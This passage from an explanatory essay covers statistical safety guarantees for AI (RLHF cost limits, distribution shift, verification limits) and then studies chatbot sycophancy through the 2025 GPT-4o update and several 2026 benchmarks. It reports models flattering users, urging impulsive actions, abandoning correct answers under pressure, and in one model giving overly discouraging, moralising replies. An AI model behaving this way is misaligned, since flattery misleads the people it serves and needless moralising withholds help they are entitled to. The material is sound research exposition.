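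If the developer based the safety test on human judgements instead, the theorem would put an upper limit on how often people judge the answers unsafe. At one minute per answer, reading the 2,995 answers needed for a limit of one in 1,000 would take about 50 hours. A limit of one in a million would take about 50,000 hours, or about 25 years of full-time work.

### Averages and rare disasters

HC-RLHF, like Safe RLHF, limits only the average cost. In this invented example, a model writes five answers before training and five after, and the table lists their costs from lowest to highest.

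| | Lowest | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | Highest | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| After training | −8 | −7 | −6 | −5 | 6 | −4 |

The average has improved by 4, but the worst answer is much worse. *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method called RAD (Risk-sensitive Alignment via Dominance), which compares the two rows position by position. Ideally, the trained model's cost would be no higher at any position, which statisticians call first-order stochastic dominance.

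That condition is hard to train for directly, so RAD averages the improvements over all positions and requires the average to reach a minimum. The developer can weight some positions more heavily than others. For example, a hospital might count only the most harmful 5% of answers, while the developer of a general assistant might weight all answers equally.

This average counts improvements but doesn't subtract deteriorations. In the example, the cost falls by 6 at four positions and rises at the fifth, so with equal weights the average improvement is 24/5 = 4.8. If the required minimum were 4, RAD would accept the model even though its worst answer is worse than before. With all the weight on the highest cost, the improvement is zero and RAD would reject the model. Chittepu and colleagues prove that if no position gets worse, meeting the minimum lowers the weighted cost by at least that amount.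 They say that deteriorations typically shrink towards zero during training, but the constraint doesn't enforce this.

They tested seven ways of weighting the positions on a 3-billion-parameter model, training it three times with each. The table shows four of the seven. The last two columns show results on HarmBench, a set of prompts designed to provoke harmful answers, with another language model judging the answers. The remaining comparisons were ties.

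| Method | Answers the cost model rated safe | Less harmful than Safe RLHF | More harmful than Safe RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 55% | 12% | 68% |
| Safe RLHF | 93% | – | – |
| RAD, equal weights | 92% | 38% | 40% |
| RAD, weight around one chosen position | 88% | 40% | 32% |
| RAD, weight only on the highest costs | 97% | 29% | 25% |
| RAD, weight rising exponentially with cost | 96% | 28% | 20% |

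RAD with equal weights did about as well as Safe RLHF, so comparing whole distributions did not help by itself. The benefit seems to come from giving more weight to the highest costs, though some of the differences on HarmBench are no larger than the variation between training runs. However, the version that counted only the highest costs had a higher average cost than Safe RLHF, and its answers won less often in comparisons scored by the reward model.

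RAD has no held-out safety test, so it offers no confidence level. It also estimates the costs from samples. If a disastrous answer occurs once in a million times, a sample of 1,000 answers has about a 99.9% chance of missing it, and training can't make that answer less likely if it never appears in the samples.

### When the people or their questions change

The guarantee for HC-RLHF assumes that users send the same mix of prompts as in the test. The researchers acknowledge that this mix may change. Harmful requests that were rare may become common, and people may reword a request until it gets past the model's defences. In *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, some of the same researchers later proposed a method that leaves the model unchanged and uses a small sample of prompts to set the penalty for harm. They warn that this method may also be sensitive to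 differences between the sample and the prompts users send.

A guarantee can still hold when the mix of prompts changes, if the developer can limit the size of the change. If no kind of prompt is more than ten times as common in use as it was in the test, a failure rate below one in 1,000 in the test means a rate below one in 100 in use. To keep the rate in use below one in 1,000, the developer would need about 30,000 tests without a failure instead of 3,000. But if a kind of prompt never occurred in testing, no multiple can describe how much more common it has become, and the test gives no bound on the failure rate for those prompts.

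Fairness constraints have the same weakness. *Fairness Transferability Subject to Bounded Distribution Shift* (2022) gives the example of a classifier that predicts income and is trained on 2014 data for a US state. It may become both less accurate and less fair, as measured by demographic parity, when reused on 2018 data. The paper calculates how far a fairness violation can grow when the shift stays within a given bound.

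Stephen Giguere, Philip Thomas and other researchers designed a family of algorithms called Shifty for one kind of change, demographic shift, in which the proportions of different groups change but the people within each group stay statistically the same. Buchner, Schutte and colleagues repeated the experiments with the original code and, in *[Re] Fairness Guarantees under Demographic Shift*, described the goal as fairness guarantees that hold with high confidence even after such a shift.

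For example, suppose a university's classifier misses 10% of qualified men of every age, 8% of qualified women under 25 and 28% of qualified women 25 or over. Only 10% of the qualified women in the training records are in the older group, so the classifier misses 10% of qualified women overall, the same rate as for men. If the older group later makes up half of the qualified women, the classifier will miss 18% of them overall. The gap between the sexes will then be 8 percentage points, which exceeds a limit of 5.

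The engineer can prepare for this without any data from future applicants. If the user is confident that the share of older women will stay between 10% and 30%, the algorithm can test the least favourable mix in that range. At 30%, the classifier would miss 14% of qualified women, so the gap would be 4 points and the constraint would hold. *A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability* (Taturyan, Laclau and Clémençon, 2026) also gives guarantees that hold for any demographic mix within a range.

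All of this depends on the 8% and 28% figures staying the same. If a new entrance exam makes it harder to identify qualified older women, changing the proportions in the calculation will not reveal the problem. Similarly, if a patient takes up running and none of the old days included exercise, giving some of those days more weight cannot prepare the insulin pump for the change.

### What proof can and cannot add

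Rice's theorem, from 1953, shows that no program can read the code of every possible AI system and correctly decide whether the system will ever misbehave. The theorem applies to any property of what programs do, rather than how their code is written. If some programs have the property and others lack it, no procedure can correctly decide for every program whether it has the property.

The proof relies on the halting problem. Alan Turing showed that no procedure can decide, for every program and input, whether the program eventually stops. If a perfect checker existed for the property "never gives a lethal dose", it could be used to decide this. For any program and input, we could write a pump controller that runs the program on that input and gives a lethal dose if the program ever stops. The controller is safe if and only if the program runs forever, so checking the controller would solve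 the halting problem. A perfect checker therefore cannot exist. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) gives the general version of this argument.

But a pump doesn't have to run an arbitrary program. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) argue in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* that developers should build systems from parts with proven properties, combined in ways that preserve those properties. Some systems are simple enough to check completely. If the dose calculator accepts only whole numbers, with glucose from 0 to 600 mg/dL and carbohydrate from 0 to 200 grams, it has 120,801 possible inputs, and a computer can check the dose for each one.

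A neural network with a fixed number of layers always finishes its calculation, so a computer could in principle check every input of a fixed length. But a 125-character message takes up about 1,000 bits, which allows around 10³⁰¹ different inputs, far too many to check in practice.

Melo and colleagues therefore suggest filtering the outputs. A judging function checks each output before it takes effect and replaces any unacceptable one with an output known to be acceptable. A cap on the pump's total dose over four hours works this way. If the pump counts its doses correctly, the cap holds for every patient on every day, without a δ or any assumption about how the patient lives. But the cap doesn't guarantee that 15 units is a safe limit for this patient. Melo and colleagues accept that the main difficulty in practice is defining the judging function.

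Agents make proof harder because they call a model repeatedly and may never stop. A filter that approves each output separately may also miss harm that builds up over many steps. Melo and colleagues recommend building in a guaranteed stopping point, such as a maximum number of steps, so that a checker can in principle examine everything the agent might do. The inputs also need a maximum length, because a program that always stops may still accept infinitely many of them. Even with both limits, the check may show that the agent is unsafe.

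A partial proof can greatly reduce the amount of testing needed. With tests alone, it takes about three billion clean runs to show that a program fails less than once in a billion runs. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) calculates the reduction when a proof covers all but a small share of cases. If the proof covers 99.9% of cases, three million clean runs on the remaining 0.1% are enough, provided that those cases don't become more common in use.

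## Flattery by chatbots as a test case

A common complaint about chatbots is that they tell people what they want to hear. Researchers call this sycophancy, meaning that a model agrees with, praises or validates people more than it should. People can easily give examples but would struggle to say how much agreement is too much. Developers have already tried to measure sycophancy and remove it through training, so all four premises can be checked against the results.

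### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, which about 500 million people used each week. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later.

OpenAI first explained, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gave a longer account. ChatGPT's training combines several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and changed how the model used memory and recent information. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main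 reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. Neither account reports an experiment that isolates the effect of the thumbs ratings.

A thumbs-up shows that someone liked an answer when they read it. A person who is told that quitting their job tomorrow is brave may give the answer a thumbs-up and regret the decision a month later. The signal met Premise 3, because ChatGPT's users supply plenty of clicks, but it failed Premise 2, because people can like advice that they later regret following.

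Before the launch, OpenAI ran automated tests and safety tests, had staff experts talk to the model, and tried it with a small number of users. The automated results were generally good and the users seemed to like the model. But OpenAI judges user trials partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, so this trial had the same weakness as the new reward signal.

None of the launch tests measured sycophancy, although the Model Spec already discouraged it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the favourable numbers, a decision it later called wrong. The weak point at this stage was Premise 1, because the company had a written rule against the behaviour but had not turned it into anything that could stop a launch.

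OpenAI then began adding sycophancy tests to its launch process. It said it would give more weight to long-term satisfaction when using feedback, and would consider letting volunteers try some models early. It also committed to blocking a launch over behaviour or personality problems even when the only evidence is the testers' judgment. The last commitment is probably the most useful, since it also covers behaviour that nobody has written a test for yet.

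### Three definitions

**Abandoning a correct answer.** In *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026) ask a model factual questions. When it answers correctly, they suggest a wrong answer and ask whether it is sure. The caving rate is the share of correct answers that become wrong. When it answers incorrectly, they give it a relevant reference note and count how often it corrects itself. A model that never changed its answers would have a perfect caving rate of zero but would never correct a mistake.

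**Shifting further than the evidence warrants.** Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025), in *BASIL*, ask for probabilities instead of answers, so their measure also works where nobody knows the truth. Let X be a claim and E some evidence about it. The model estimates how likely X is without the evidence, and how likely the evidence would be if X were true or false. Bayes' rule then gives the probability the model ought to state once it has the evidence:

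P\*(X | E) = P(E | X) P(X) / [P(E | X) P(X) + P(E | not X) P(not X)]

The distance between this figure and the one the model actually states is its Bayesian error. To look for sycophancy, the researchers add an opinion that X is true. Since anybody's opinion may be evidence, they attribute it to a third person in one version and to the user in another, and measure the difference:

user shift = ln(odds of X when the user believes X) − ln(odds of X when a third person believes X)

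*ELEPHANT* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) treats flattery as protecting the user's "face", the sociologist Erving Goffman's term for the image of themselves that people want others to accept. In its benchmark, models respond to requests for advice, and a judging model marks whether each reply validates the person's feelings or perspective, avoids clear guidance, or accepts the person's framing of the situation. The score for each behaviour is the model's rate minus the human rate. On general advice questions, the 11 models tested validated the person 72% of the time, compared with 22% for humans.

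Another score measures moral sycophancy by presenting the model with conflicts, once from each side. The model told both people that they were not in the wrong in 48% of the conflicts. This score doesn't depend on the researchers' view of who was right.

### One conversation under all three

Suppose a man with diabetes felt shaky one evening, and the next day he asks a chatbot whether his blood sugar was low. The chatbot puts the probability at 80%, which follows from Bayes' rule if it considered low and normal sugar equally likely beforehand and shakiness four times as likely with low sugar. The man replies that he thinks he was only tired. If he had presented this as a friend's opinion, the chatbot would have said 75%. His glucose sensor recorded 58 mg/dL that evening, so his sugar was low.

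The table shows how the three definitions classify three possible replies.

| The chatbot's second reply | Abandons a correct answer? | Shifts more for the user? | Protects his self-image? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowers its estimate to 60% and says it's natural to snap when someone fusses | No | Yes | Yes |
| Lowers its estimate to 75% and says it's natural to snap when someone fusses | No | No | Yes |
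| Lowers its estimate to 45% and says he was wrong to snap | Yes | Yes | No |

In the first row, the chatbot still rates it more likely than not that his sugar was low, so the caving rate shows no change. But the odds that he was only tired are 40 to 60, double the odds of 25 to 75 when the opinion was a friend's. This is a user shift of ln 2, or about 0.69.

The man might disagree with each of these verdicts. He felt the symptoms, so his opinion may deserve more weight than a friend's, and the larger shift could be reasonable. Comparing the user with a third person works better in Atwell and colleagues' tasks, such as predicting how other people's conversation will end, because the user has no inside knowledge there. A kind nurse could give the reply in the second row, and Cheng and colleagues agree that whether validation is appropriate depends on the context. The caving rate can also be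 unfair, because if the chatbot had started at 52%, a reasonable drop to 48% would have turned a correct answer into a wrong one.

All three can be calculated, at least when someone knows the correct answer or supplies a judge, so the main difficulty is Premise 2. The choice of definition also affects which models appear sycophantic. Google's Gemini was the least sycophantic model on ELEPHANT and GPT-4o was among the more sycophantic, but an earlier benchmark of explicit agreement ranked them in the opposite order.

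### Training against each measure

Many researchers have attributed sycophancy to training on human preferences. Cheng and colleagues found some support for this in several preference datasets, where 38% of the preferred answers to advice questions validated the person, compared with 33% of the rejected ones. But *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) traced sycophancy through fully open training pipelines and found that it arises mainly earlier, when models learn to predict text and then to imitate example answers. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) describes conflicting results on this question and attributes the conflict partly to differences in measurement. Removing a bad feedback signal may therefore leave much of the sycophancy in place.

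Ma and colleagues tried to train four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters to stop caving. They used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers without a separate reward model. They tested each model on four datasets, and caving fell in 12 of the 16 combinations. In nine of those 12, the model also became less likely to correct a mistake when given good evidence in at least one of the two ways they presented it. Some of these losses were small, but in one severe case, on a fact-checking dataset, Llama-3.1-8B's caving rate fell by 33 percentage points and its rate of justified corrections fell by as much as 54. Caving became more common in the other four combinations, all of which involved the model that had caved least before training.

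Training the models both to avoid caving and to accept justified correction helped, but in 7 of the 16 combinations they still didn't improve at both. The researchers found that many of the same internal components drive the two behaviours, which may be why they are hard to separate through training.

Reply length may matter too. *Room to Reconsider* (2026) found that caving and self-correction rise and fall together when a model can't finish its reasoning, but not when it can. A benchmark that allows only short replies could therefore exaggerate the trade-off.

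Cheng and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with DPO, using a separate run for each form of sycophancy. The table shows the model's scores on general advice questions, in percentage points above the human rate. The scores after training come from held-out questions.

| Training | Validation | Avoiding clear guidance | Accepting the framing |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59 | 73 | 30 |
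| Against validation | −12 | 36 | 27 |
| Against avoiding clear guidance | 6 | −4 | 18 |
| Against accepting the framing | 53 | 67 | 32 |

Training against validation also made the model's guidance much clearer, but it reduced validation too far, to below the human rate. Training against accepting the person's framing had almost no effect on that behaviour. To challenge a framing, a model has to notice an assumption that the person never stated, which is probably harder to learn than leaving out a sympathetic sentence. The model trained to give clear guidance told both sides of a conflict that they were not in the wrong in 75% of cases, up from 68%.

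Atwell and colleagues trained a 1-billion-parameter Llama model to state probabilities consistent with Bayes' rule. In one version, they fine-tuned it on its own most consistent estimates. The table shows average shifts in log odds when the model gave each estimate once.

| Shift | Before training | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| From no opinion to a third person's opinion | −0.04 | 0.66 |
| From a third person's opinion to the user's | 1.16 | 0.12 |
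| Total, from no opinion to the user's | 1.16 | 0.78 |

The user shift fell by 90%, but the total effect of the user's opinion fell by only a third, because the model had begun to follow third persons as well. A score that subtracts one shift from another can improve because the wrong term has changed. When the researchers sampled five estimates for each question, the total effect rose from 0.51 to 0.77. A second version, which used DPO to favour the more consistent of two estimates, did better and reduced the total effect under both methods. Premise 4 was the weak point here, as it was with the stubborn models that Ma and colleagues produced.

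Other methods seem to avoid some of these side effects. Mohsin, Bilal and colleagues (2026), in *Pressure, What Pressure?*, split the reward into five parts, including one for resisting pressure and one for staying faithful to the evidence provided. Sycophancy fell on all their measures in five models. It also fell by up to 17 points on a test in which the prompt hints at an answer, a kind of pressure the training had not included.

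Prompts can reduce sycophancy without any training. In *SWAY*, Bhalla and Gligorić (2026) found that telling models not to be sycophantic helped moderately and sometimes backfired. Having models consider what they would answer if the person had suggested the opposite reduced sycophancy to near zero by their measure, and the models still responded to real evidence.

### Where models stood in 2026

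Anthropic looked for sycophancy in a sample of real conversations from March and April 2026 in which people asked its Claude models for personal guidance. An automatic classifier judged whether Claude was willing to push back, kept its position when challenged, praised ideas only as much as they deserved and spoke frankly. According to Anthropic's report, as quoted by Willison (2026), Claude was sycophantic in 9% of the conversations overall, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality.

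The company then wrote artificial relationship scenarios that recreated the pressures Claude tended to give in to, such as a flood of one-sided detail. According to Analytics Vidhya's *How People are Figuring Out Life With Claude*, Claude wrote two replies to each scenario and another copy of Claude graded them against a description of the ideal behaviour. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.7, which had this training, was sycophantic half as often as Opus 4.6 in relationship guidance and also improved in other domains. Since Anthropic both wrote the description of the ideal and ran the test, the result depends on Premise 2, that people would draw the line between support and flattery where the company did.

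Claude Sonnet 5, a later model, shows a mild form of the opposite fault. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that sycophancy was "markedly improved" compared with Sonnet 4.6, but that "wet blanket" replies, which are too discouraging, dismissive or moralising, had become slightly more common. Anthropic would have missed this increase if it had measured only sycophancy.

Most researchers test models through an API, which lets a program send requests directly to a model, but most people use an app or website. Even a good test can therefore measure a different system from the one people use. Klem and Peters (2026), in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, gave the same ELEPHANT questions to four models both ways. The scores in the table combine the four ELEPHANT measures and, unlike the earlier scores, don't subtract a human rate.

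| Model | Sycophantic through the API | Sycophantic on the consumer website |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.3 | 64% | 82% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 45% | 64% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 47% | 57% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 68% | 61% |

These were not the developers' strongest models, and some of the replies may have been polite rather than flattering. The moral score is harder to attribute to politeness, because it counts only contradictory verdicts. That score was 24 points higher on the website than through the API for ChatGPT, but 39 points lower for DeepSeek (43% compared with 82%), so a developer couldn't correct API results by adding a fixed amount.

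Consumer products often add their own instructions, safety filters and memory to a model, but the study couldn't determine which of these caused the differences. For Premise 4, these additions are a distribution shift that the developer creates, and the remedy is to run the tests on the finished product.
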